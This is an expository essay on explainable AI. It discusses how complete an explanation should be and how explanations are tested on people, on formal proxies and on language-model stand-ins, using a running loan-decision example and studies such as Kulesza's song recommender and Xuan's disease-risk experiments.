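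But more detail didn't always help. The fullest version of the blizzard explanation repeated each part of the weather forecast several times, with phrases such as "consequently, high winds have been forecast". When Blom and colleagues compared full versions like this with versions that left out only the trivial steps, 65% of participants said the full version added no helpful information. Its average rating was higher for completeness (5.89 against 5.35) but lower for satisfaction (5.14 against 5.57). The difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. The evidence on completeness is unclear, because the main text reports no significant difference on any question, while the appendix gives a p-value of 0.018 for completeness.

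Five people with a defence background gave similar ratings and also disliked repetition and obvious facts. One of them valued the definition of illegal fishing, which can apply even when no fish are involved. The study measured what people liked, so it can't show whether the longer explanations helped anyone make a better decision. Miller cites an experiment on song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, in which fuller explanations improved people's understanding of the system.

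A different kind of study suggests which omissions people notice. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, asked 51 students to explain how five devices work, including a zipper and a flush toilet. After they tried, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.23 to 3.54 out of 7. The drop was larger when students thought their explanation covered little of the possible information or left out big, important parts, and when the explanation contained fewer causal links. Leaving out small details did not significantly predict a larger drop. These students were judging their own explanations, and people may judge a lender's explanation differently.

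On this evidence, most people don't want every cause, but they often want more than one. They want the main steps and the links between them, without anything they consider obvious.

### When a short answer isn't enough

A contrastive answer can be complete only if the explainer has the right foil. People often guess it well from context, but a computer may not. Miller suggests asking the person, or inferring the foil from gestures or eye movements. Another option is to default to a normal case. If a system diagnoses someone with glaucoma, for example, it could compare them with typical people who don't have the disease.

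A lender could likewise compare each successful applicant with a typical refused one. If most refused applicants have high debt, the default answer would be "because your debt is low". That doesn't help an applicant who is wondering about a friend with low debt and neither of the other features. The lender could avoid guessing by giving an answer for each row of the table, but the explanation would then be much longer.

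Even with the right foil, a contrastive explanation can hide discrimination. Suppose the lender also deducts 2 points from anyone born abroad, and two people born abroad apply. The first has all three features, scores 3 and gets a loan. The second has a steady income and low debt but no long credit history, scores 1 and is refused. If the second applicant asks why the first got a loan, "a long credit history" is a true answer that passes both parts of Hesslow's test. Yet without the deduction, the second applicant would have scored 3 and got a loan too. The explanation leaves out the deduction because it applies to both applicants, like the oxygen in the barns.

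Comparing the second applicant with someone born locally who has the same three features would expose the deduction. But the applicant would have to know such a person, or already suspect the lender. Preferring abnormal causes makes this problem worse, because a discriminatory rule the lender applies every day is normal. Selection also lets the lender give whichever true cause is most persuasive.

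An auditor therefore can't rely on the habits of everyday explanation, because an auditor wants to know about every rule that could affect a decision, including rules no applicant has thought to ask about. The engineers who maintain a system have similar needs. Blom and colleagues accept that the reasoning system's full record, though too complex for most users, may suit an engineer looking for faults.

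Miller's survey is compatible with giving some people fuller explanations, because it covers everyday explanation and he acknowledges that his findings won't be feasible to apply everywhere. It is also possible to select causes without discarding the rest, so a lender could give applicants short answers and auditors the full attribution.

He also thinks an explanation should often be a conversation. In his example, a person asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program replies that the animal has eight legs. The person then asks how it counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it didn't choose "octopus", which also has eight. The last answer is that the program classifies only arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Each answer is short, but together they reveal much more than the first alone. Still, a conversation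 reveals only what somebody asks about, and the applicant born abroad has no reason to ask about the deduction.

In 2023 he proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system would give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending a decision and then explaining it. A loan officer could ask for the evidence on both approval and refusal, so the system wouldn't have to guess the foil. The deduction for being born abroad would count as evidence against approval, and the officer would see it unless the system left it out.

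## Who should judge an explanation, and by what test?

A lender who asks for a model that predicts repayment may get one that deducts points from people born abroad, because the lender didn't mention discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations because requests leave out requirements like this one. When the people who commission a system can't list everything they want from it, they can't test it for everything, but seeing how it reaches its decisions lets them check for requirements they left out.

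Doshi-Velez and Kim call such a gap an incompleteness in the formal statement of the problem. They describe five situations in which one arises:

- Scientific understanding: a researcher wants knowledge, but nobody can state fully what knowledge is, so the researcher asks for explanations that can be turned into it.
- Safety: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system, such as a partly self-driving car, might fail.
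- Ethics: a lender may want a fair model, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and there may be biases it never thought of.
- Mismatched objectives: a clinical system may aim only to control cholesterol, when the doctor also needs patients to stick to the treatment.
- Trade-offs: two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

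Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for that. Similarly, a lender with only 200 repayment records can put a margin of error on its forecasts. But if the lender forgot to state a requirement, its description of the problem is incomplete, and a margin of error doesn't account for the omission.

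Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long study and use have given people enough reason to trust the system. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

This kind of incompleteness is a property of the problem statement, whereas completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense is a property of the explanation. Explanations can make the effects of a gap in the problem statement visible, so an explanation is complete enough for a purpose if it exposes the gap that matters for that purpose. A printout of a neural network's 50 million parameters describes the network perfectly, but nobody would find a discriminatory rule by reading it. The sentence "We deduct 2 points from anyone born abroad" exposes the rule at once, although nobody could predict a loan decision from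 that sentence alone. LIME's short list of words was similarly useful because it showed that a text classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host".

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing explanations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and a real task. To test the lender's explanations this way, researchers could add the deduction for being born abroad to some models and leave it out of others. They would ask the lender's auditors to look for it, give explanations to only half of them, and count how many deductions each group finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim add an important baseline, how well explanations written by people help others with the same task. *Evaluating Explainability*, a 2025 framework for medical AI, holds that only studies with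 medical professionals can show that an explanation is useful to them, for instance because they do a task better or faster with it.

It would be harder to test whether explanations help loan officers make better decisions. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) point out in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, that a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers could therefore check only some of the officers' decisions against what happened.

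Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but gives them a simpler task. Members of the public might answer questions about an invented lender, which is cheaper than hiring auditors and allows a larger experiment. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers calculate a formal measure, such as the number of features in an explanation, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best after experiments with people have validated the type of explanation or the measure. They also allow it when a method is still immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

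### Three tests for the loan model

Doshi-Velez and Kim list three examples of human-grounded tests, all easy to set up for the applicant who has all three features.

In a forced choice test, participants see two explanations of the approval and pick the better one. They might compare "income 2 points, debt 2, credit history 1" with "we approve anyone who has a steady income and low debt". This takes seconds but only measures preference. Participants who have never seen the lender's formula can't tell whether either explanation is true, so they might pick a false one.

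In a forward simulation test, participants read an explanation and then predict the model's output for another loan applicant. This is close to Gilpin and colleagues' idea of completeness, with a person making the prediction. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. For example, if the output for someone with a steady income, a long credit history and high debt is "decline", then "decline" is the correct answer even if that person is certain to repay.

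In a counterfactual simulation test, participants see the explanation, the applicant and the decision, and say what would have to change to reverse the decision. For the successful applicant, the researcher could ask which single feature, if the applicant lost it, would change the decision to a refusal.

Suppose participants know that approval takes 3 points, and treat whichever explanation they read as the lender's whole policy.

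| Explanation | Forward simulation on all 8 inputs | Applicant they get wrong | Answer to the counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 2, debt 2, credit history 1 | 7 right | income and credit history, but high debt | none of them (wrong) |
| We approve anyone with low debt | 7 right | low debt only | low debt (right) |
| We approve anyone with a steady income and low debt | 7 right | low debt and credit history, but no income | income or low debt (half right) |

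Forward simulation on all eight inputs can't distinguish these three explanations, because each leads to exactly one mistake. But the mistakes concern different applicants, so a researcher who tests only four applicants could make any of the explanations look worst by including the applicant it gets wrong and leaving out the two that the others get wrong. The counterfactual question does distinguish them, and the low-debt rule does best, though it is false for one type of applicant.

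Even someone who has read no explanation can get five of the eight right by always answering "decline", so an experiment needs a comparison group that gets no explanations.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a form of forward simulation to examine whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict how the models will answer altered questions. It included a study with 28 student volunteers.

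### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that an evaluation should match the claim it supports. If a lender claims that its explanations help auditors find discrimination, it should test them with auditors or with people doing a closely related task. If a researcher claims only to have found a faster way to produce short rules, measuring the method's speed and the rules' length is enough, but those measurements don't show that the rules help auditors find discrimination.

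They hope that cheap tests will eventually predict the results of expensive ones. To find out which do, they propose a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. One cell might show how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

A computer could then look for a few hidden factors behind the results. It would give each task t and each method m a short list of numbers, u and v, chosen so that

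result(t, m) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Researchers could use the lists to predict the results in empty cells, as a recommendation service predicts whether someone will like a film they haven't seen. Filling enough cells to begin with is difficult because each one requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest shared collections of problems with experts available to judge them, such as loan cases in which a lawyer decides whether discrimination took place.

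They also guess at what the hidden factors might be. For tasks, they suggest:

- whether the person needs to understand one decision or the whole model
- which part of the problem statement is incomplete, and how badly
- how much time the person has
- how much the person knows about the subject

Preventing medical errors at a bedside and moderating social media posts might need similar explanations, since both involve quick decisions about single cases. But a scientist studying a large data set may have days to read an explanation. Experts may also prefer a larger model over a smaller, more opaque one if the larger model confirms what they know.

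For methods, the factors concern the basic units of an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. The factors cover what the units are, how many there are, whether they form larger structures, how they interact, and how well people understand any uncertainty in them. The last term of the loan formula, 2BC, is an interaction. The lender could define an "established borrower" as someone with low debt and a long credit history, and say that being one earns 2 extra points. This adds a definition but removes the multiplication. A simple experiment could settle whether this helps.

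### What researchers test in practice

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported their method only with examples that looked convincing. About 58% used a quantitative test, and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of those user studies involved experts in the subject, so about one paper in twenty reached the application-grounded level. Relying on examples alone became less common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

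Nauta and colleagues argue that no single score can capture the quality of an explanation, and propose twelve properties instead.

| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
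| Contrastivity | Does it answer "why not?" or "what if?" |
| Covariate complexity | Are its features, and the way they combine, easy to understand? |
| Compactness | How long is it? |
| Composition | How is it organised and presented? |
| Confidence | Does it give probabilities, and are they accurate? |
| Context | Is it relevant to the user's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know and believe? |
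| Controllability | Can the user interact with it or correct it? |

A correct explanation contains "nothing but the truth", and a complete one contains "the whole truth". Nauta and colleagues divide completeness into how much of the model's internal reasoning an explanation describes and how well it accounts for the outputs. The proxy 2A + 3B + 2C − 2 accounts fully for the loan decisions but does not fully describe the model's reasoning.

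The papers in the review tested coherence and completeness about outputs more often than any other properties. Relying on coherence alone is risky. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some heat maps meant to explain image classifiers look very like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may assume that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the classifier's learned numbers with random ones and producing the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the classifier learned, but a map that changes may still be wrong.

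A larger count found that a much smaller share of papers tested explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

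This figure is probably too low. The search terms didn't include "user study", and papers without those terms in their titles or abstracts counted as having no human test. Nauta and colleagues' percentages imply about 69 papers with user studies at twelve conferences, more than half of Suh and colleagues' total for the whole field. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people.

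Even among the 253 papers they read, 109 had no human test, sometimes because the researchers considered their method explainable by design. Of the 128 that had one, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many used students in place of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an explanation that contained obvious mistakes.

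Meanwhile, researchers have developed many more tests that don't involve people. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups. It lists seven qualities that the measures try to capture: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. None is called completeness, though coverage is close in meaning. At the Dagstuhl seminar, the philosopher Timo Speith reported preliminary results from a review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations, many with overlapping or ambiguous names.

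The seminar's participants concluded that the purpose of an explanation determines which of these properties matter. For an audit, they chose the auditor's actual understanding of the system, the fidelity and stability of the explanations, how many cases the explanations cover, and the auditor's reported trust. They considered the joint performance of people and AI irrelevant to audits, although it is often the main goal elsewhere. A lender could therefore give its auditors and its loan officers different explanations of the same model and judge each explanation by a different test.

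### Do proxy scores predict what people think?

Doshi-Velez and Kim allow formal measures to replace human judges once experiments have validated those measures. The evidence so far gives little support for many of the measures in use.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a study of written explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. People rated how clear and how informative the explanations were, and the researchers compared these ratings with 11 automatic scores. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The best automatic score reached a correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings, while the clarity and informativeness ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

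Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether seven common measures of counterfactual explanations match people's ratings. They generated counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, picked a varied sample of 85, and asked 167 people to rate 12 each for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The correlations between the measures and the ratings were generally weak and differed greatly between the three data sets. Combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings and often made the predictions worse.

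One of the seven measures is called completeness, in yet another sense. It is the share of the most important features' SHAP scores that belongs to features the counterfactual changes:

completeness = Σ |φᵢ| over the important features that change / Σ |φᵢ| over all the important features

For the successful loan applicant, with scores of 2, 2 and 1, there are five ways to turn the approval into a refusal:

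| Counterfactual | Completeness |
|---|---|
| High debt | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| High debt and a short credit history | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| No steady income and a short credit history | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| No steady income and high debt | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| All three features lost | 5/5 = 1 |

The last counterfactual gets a perfect score, but it shows only that an applicant with nothing in their favour would be refused. The first gets the lowest score, although it is the most useful to an applicant who is thinking of borrowing more. So it isn't surprising if people's ratings don't match this measure.

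Liedeker and colleagues' study had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, enough to detect strong correlations reliably but not moderate ones. One of the five questions asked whether the model's prediction was accurate, so the combined rating was partly a judgement of the model. The study shows that these measures are poor substitutes for people's opinions, but a high rating doesn't show that an explanation would help anyone do anything.

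The loan model suggests why a formal measure can miss usefulness. A refused applicant whose only favourable feature is low debt could get the loan by gaining either a steady income or a long credit history. Each counterfactual changes one feature, so the two score equally on a measure that counts changes. But the applicant might find a job within weeks, while a long credit history takes years. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose judging such advice by its average benefit to everyone who receives it, counting the benefit as zero for anyone who doesn't follow it. Advice that nobody can follow would score zero, however few features it involved changing.

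### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers now use language models in place of participants, which makes large experiments much cheaper. *ConSim* (2025) ran simulation tests in which language models read concept-based explanations and predicted another model's outputs. It presents the results as an approximation that can help researchers decide whether a study with people is worth running, not as a replacement for one. *XAI-Arena* (2026) uses language models to judge the quality of explanations. It notes that in tasks such as summarising text, their judgements have agreed moderately to strongly with people's, but depend on the wording of the prompt and the model used.

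Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models' results match people's. They adapted five studies with human participants for 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They expected a language model to rank the explanations in the same order as people, but not to get the same scores. They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer.

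Write μᵢ for people's average result with explanation i, and εᵢ for the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The order of explanations i and j is certain to be the same if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Suppose people predict 70% of loan decisions correctly with one explanation and 60% with another. A language model that scores 95% and 90% overestimates their accuracy by 25 and 30 points. These errors differ by 5 points, less than the 10-point gap between the explanations, so the first explanation still scores higher. If the language model scored 90% and 95% instead, its errors would differ by 15 points and the second explanation would score higher.

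Language models are therefore least reliable as stand-ins for people when two explanations have similar effects. In one of the original studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. They got 63.6% of answers right with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with none. If a language model's errors on the first two conditions differed by more than 2.2 points, it could rank them in the wrong order. Kenny and colleagues also had to replace the blood alcohol formula with invented data, because the real formula was probably in the language models' training data and their correct answers might not have depended on the explanations.

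The results were encouraging but uneven. For six kinds of explanation of film recommendations, GPT-5's average ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with people's (this measure compares the ratings themselves, not their ranks). In another study, 70 healthcare professionals had each used one of three explanation dashboards to improve a model. Twelve of the 14 language models produced rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of these correlations were clearly above zero when Kenny and colleagues resampled the data. Even a positive correlation is weak evidence here, because three explanations have only six possible orders, and half of these correlate positively with any given order.

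The human comparison groups have limits too. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, a 2025 study, compared language models with 38 people, most of them researchers and students. A language model that agreed with them might still be a poor guide to what loan applicants need. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, did not accurately simulate 30 participants, though the task did not involve explanations.

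A language model that stands in for people when judging completeness could favour explanations too long for anyone to use. In the German credit data, the average applicant had 59 sufficient reasons, a list that a language model can read in an instant but most people would never finish. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement user testing and don't expect them to replace it.

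### Objections to testing explanations on people

Some researchers think people are the wrong judges of whether an explanation is true. Ancona and colleagues, quoted by Nauta and colleagues, argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that reflect what the network does. This is a good objection to forced choice but a weaker one to forward simulation, which marks people's answers against the model's outputs. Even there, a false explanation can do well, as the low-debt rule did. The Dagstuhl participants recommend checking an explanation's fidelity first and testing it on people afterwards, which would catch the rule's mistake before any applicant relied on it.

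Others object that participants are biased and unrepresentative, and that user studies are hard to replicate. Suh and colleagues reply that researchers accept the same problems in the standard data sets for measuring a model's accuracy, which contain their makers' biases and took years to collect. This reply answers the objection about bias better than the one about replication, because researchers can test a new model on an old data set, but participants recruited again would remember the first experiment.

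A harder problem is that small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any group of people could assess. Testing a rough early version on users may also lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy allows for both problems by including formal measures for immature methods, but nobody has yet checked that the measures work for those methods.

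The three levels also fail to separate what people believe they understand from what they do understand, because they are defined by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Forced choice records people's opinions and forward simulation tests their knowledge, yet both count as human-grounded. The Dagstuhl report recommends measuring both perceived and actual understanding and comparing them, because people who overestimate their understanding may rely on a system too much.

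Researchers also disagree about whether a test needs particular users at all. In a 2025 preprint of their review, Dembinsky and colleagues divide explanation into two stages, producing accurate information about the model and a person's interpretation of it. They argue that an evaluator can use general principles of human thinking to assess the second stage without knowing who the person is. This is plausible for an explanation's length, since everybody has limited attention, but less so for its content, because what an explanation needs to include depends on what the listener already knows, as in the experiment on George's assault charge.

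Tests of whether an explanation exposes a gap are also limited to faults that someone has thought to plant. Researchers can plant a deduction for being born abroad and count how many auditors find it, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for explanations includes biases that nobody considered in advance. An explanation that fails to reveal a planted fault is inadequate for that purpose, but it could reveal every planted fault and still hide a different kind.

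## Do people understand a system better when they are told more?

The most direct test is to explain one system to several groups, tell some groups more than others, and compare what they learn. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) did this with a program that recommends songs. They separately varied the explanations' soundness (how truthful they were) and completeness (how much of the program they described). An explanation can be complete in this sense without helping anyone predict what the program will recommend.

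The program chose artists first and then songs. Each participant named five artists, and the program searched the listening records of about 200,000 people for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's. It picked 20 other artists whom those people often played. Then 100 decision trees, each built from a different random selection of songs, voted on whether the participant would like these artists' most popular songs. The program recommended the eight songs with the most certain predictions.

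Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, listened to their songs with printed explanations in front of them. Everyone received a list of all the song features the program could use, such as tempo and loudness. The other sheets depended on the group:

| Group | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Overview of both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
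| Sound and full | a sample of the 100 real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium on both | one tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | yes | no |
| Sound but partial | a sample of the 100 real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Full but unsound | a tree with a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it, and participants filled in a questionnaire at the end. Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct statements about the program, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

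People with the sound and full sheets got three of the top four scores, though nobody scored above 8.4, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the sound and full sheets to overload people and the medium sheets to work best. People in the two high-coverage groups named an average of 5.5 features that the program used and 4.6 that it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else. Adding the program's certainty didn't help, though, and only two people mentioned it, once each.

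Soundness alone helped less. The sound but partial group had some of the worst scores. People who saw the real trees also expressed more uncertainty and asked more questions (7.0 such remarks each, against 3.3). Kulesza and colleagues think the trees absorbed their attention, because these people looked at the overview only about half as often as the full but unsound group did. But half of them never received an overview, which may explain some of the difference.

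Kulesza and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than soundness. Their results also suggest that soundness helps once coverage is high, since the group given full, sound explanations did better than the group given full but unsound ones. Three people who received unsound explanations gave the lowest trust ratings in the study, and one couldn't understand why the sheets mentioned loudness so often. They were right to doubt the single-feature trees, but they also wrongly believed that the sheets left out important information.

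Each group had only four or five people, so one unusual participant could have changed the ranking of the groups, and Kulesza and colleagues describe the study as qualitative. Participants could also raise their scores by repeating what they had read. For example, the overview describes how the program picks artists, and participants earned credit for describing the same process. They did not have to predict which song the program would recommend.

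Kulesza and colleagues later proposed four principles for explaining AI systems to people who aren't experts: be iterative, be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm the user. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later test supported them. People given explanations that followed the principles understood a classifier better than people given less sound and complete ones. That comparison can't separate the effect of soundness from that of completeness. It also doesn't establish how much a designer can add before an explanation becomes overwhelming, though Anderson and colleagues' own experiment helps to show this.

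### Describing a system and predicting it

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 university students, excluding computer science majors and anybody who had taken a course in AI. The students watched a program play a simple war game that it had learned by trial and error. At 14 points in the game, the program chose which object its tank would attack. The researchers divided the students into four groups:

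- One group saw only the game.
- One also saw salience maps, which marked the objects that most affected the program's estimates.
- One saw bars that divided the program's expected future score by source, such as damage to enemy forts.
- One saw both the maps and the bars.

Students predicted each attack before they saw its explanation. At the end, they described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against four basic facts, for instance that the program tries to maximise its score.

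Only the group with both explanations described the program significantly better than the group with none. The bars also helped some students notice a flaw in the program, which predicted that it would lose points by attacking its own side even though it never did so when it had another choice. Only eight students mentioned this, and all of them had seen the bars. The students who saw the bars also reported more mental effort than those who saw only the maps.

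The extra information did not reliably help students predict the program's decisions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. In one of these cases, a student without explanations correctly guessed that the program would attack the enemy with the least health. A student with both explanations tried to consider the tank's own health, which objects were friends and how healthy the enemies were, and guessed wrong. On two other decisions, the group with both did best, but no better than random guessing among the four options. No group's predictions showed any sign of improving over the course of the game.

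Students had eight minutes for most decisions, and those with both explanations felt more rushed than the others. The extra information might have done less harm if time had been unlimited. Still, the experiment shows that people can get better at describing a system without getting better at predicting what it will do. Kulesza and colleagues measured only how well people could describe a system, so their results don't show that fuller explanations are more complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense.

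In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested prediction with many more people. In a series of randomised experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. They saw either the model's inner workings or only its output. The versions were functionally identical, so any difference in how people behaved came from what they saw.

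People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at simulating its predictions, but they were no more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these people had too much information to deal with, although the experiments don't establish this.

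The finding matters for simulation tests, which reward people for matching the model even when it is wrong. A loan officer who has learned the formula 2A + B + 2BC could get a perfect mark on such a test and still miss a mistake in the formula. Working out the score takes attention that the officer could have spent checking whether the decision makes sense. Professionals might do better than the participants in these experiments, but someone would have to test that.

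### Which additions slow people down?

"More information" can mean several things, and some additions cost the reader more than others. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied three aspects of a set of decision rules:

- its size, measured by the number of lines and the number of terms in each output
- the number of new concepts, and whether the rules gave each concept a name or spelled it out every time
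- how often the same conditions appeared in different rules

Participants used the rules to work out an output, check a suggested output, and say whether changing the input would make a suggested output right or wrong. New concepts affected their performance more than repeated conditions did.

This gives the lender a reason to be careful with a new term such as "established borrower", which applicants would have to learn. Mentioning low debt in three rules may be tedious, but it doesn't require them to learn anything new. An explanation's length is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to use. However, these tasks test whether people can apply rules, and an applicant may care more about remembering the reason for a decision than about applying a rule quickly.

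### Showing the detail on request

Designers might reveal detail gradually to keep its benefits and avoid its drawbacks. Anik and Bunt (2026) tested this approach with 32 people in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*. Their explanations described the data used to train AI systems, including its contents and why it was collected. Participants saw either a summary or a detailed version. Some versions showed everything at once, while others used progressive disclosure, where readers open further information on request.

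People who read the detailed explanations gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and their own understanding. They preferred these explanations even though reading them took more mental effort. Average effort was still moderate, at 3.5 on a 7-point scale. Progressive disclosure didn't reliably reduce effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

In this study, the benefits of detail were in how people felt. Anik and Bunt also asked participants to list each system's strengths and weaknesses, and assessed how accurate the lists were. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), they call this a limited measure of understanding, because people can draw different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. Participants didn't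 have to make any decisions with real consequences, so the study can't show whether more detail would have improved such decisions.

Anik and Bunt warn that the detailed explanations may have increased people's confidence more than their knowledge, even though the explanations would look like a clear success by the usual measures.

### Feeling that one understands

People think they understand how things work much better than they do, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Students rated their understanding of zippers and flush toilets lower after trying to explain how they work. But users of a model rarely have to explain it to anyone, so nothing corrects their first impression of how well they understand it.

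*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues of people who read feature scores for individual predictions. The participants overestimated how much the scores had taught them and treated scores for one prediction as if they described the model in general. A satisfaction survey would have recorded their confidence without revealing the mistake.

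People may give "I understand this system" a high rating because the layout is clear or the type of chart is familiar. An applicant who reads "income 2, debt 2, credit history 1" may feel well informed, but subtract the 2 for debt from the total of 5 and wrongly conclude that they would still get the loan if they took on more debt.

### Do people notice what is missing?

Xuan and colleagues tested this kind of mistake directly. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them models that predict a person's risk of disease from up to seven health measurements. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

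- a chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual
- the full model, either as a formula or as a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one statement but not the other. For example, the importance chart shows that glucose influences the model most, but it doesn't show whether more glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk.

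People were much better at judging what an explanation showed than at recognising what it left open. When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, people judged the statement correctly 85% of the time with the two-feature map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. When the explanation left a statement open, people recognised this most often with the counterfactual, but only 39% did so. The map and the importance chart, which people found easiest to understand, were more likely to mislead them. People who drew unjustified conclusions from the importance chart or the full model were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

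Participants rated the full model lower than the map or the importance chart for sufficient detail, even though it contained everything there was to know about how it made its predictions. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that completeness means disclosure. People who can't use the detail in an explanation may feel much as if it were missing.

The design probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements each person saw, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. Survey participants may assume that every question has an answer, and a real applicant might be more cautious. The full model also may not leave questions about the combined effects of features open, because a skilled reader could work those out. The four explanations differed in format as well as content, so the experiment can't show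 how much of the difference in results came from reading a chart instead of a formula.

People can also think that a complete explanation leaves something out. Everyone in the song experiment assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though their sheets listed every feature. One participant reread the list several times before deciding that the program probably didn't have the lyrics. People may therefore need to be told when a list is complete.

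### Pairing explanations

Designers could also state an explanation's limits. Anik and Bunt suggest warning labels, such as a note that information about training data can't show whether an individual prediction is fair. But any explanation leaves out a great deal, and listing all the omissions would give people more to read.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose adding a second explanation, chosen to correct the mistake that people are most likely to make with the first. The second one should offer something new, possibly at a different level of detail, without much repetition. It should also share enough with the first for people to connect them. They express the balance as

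IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, and IG(Y, X) is the amount it adds. The largest gain isn't always best, because two explanations with nothing in common would be hard to combine.

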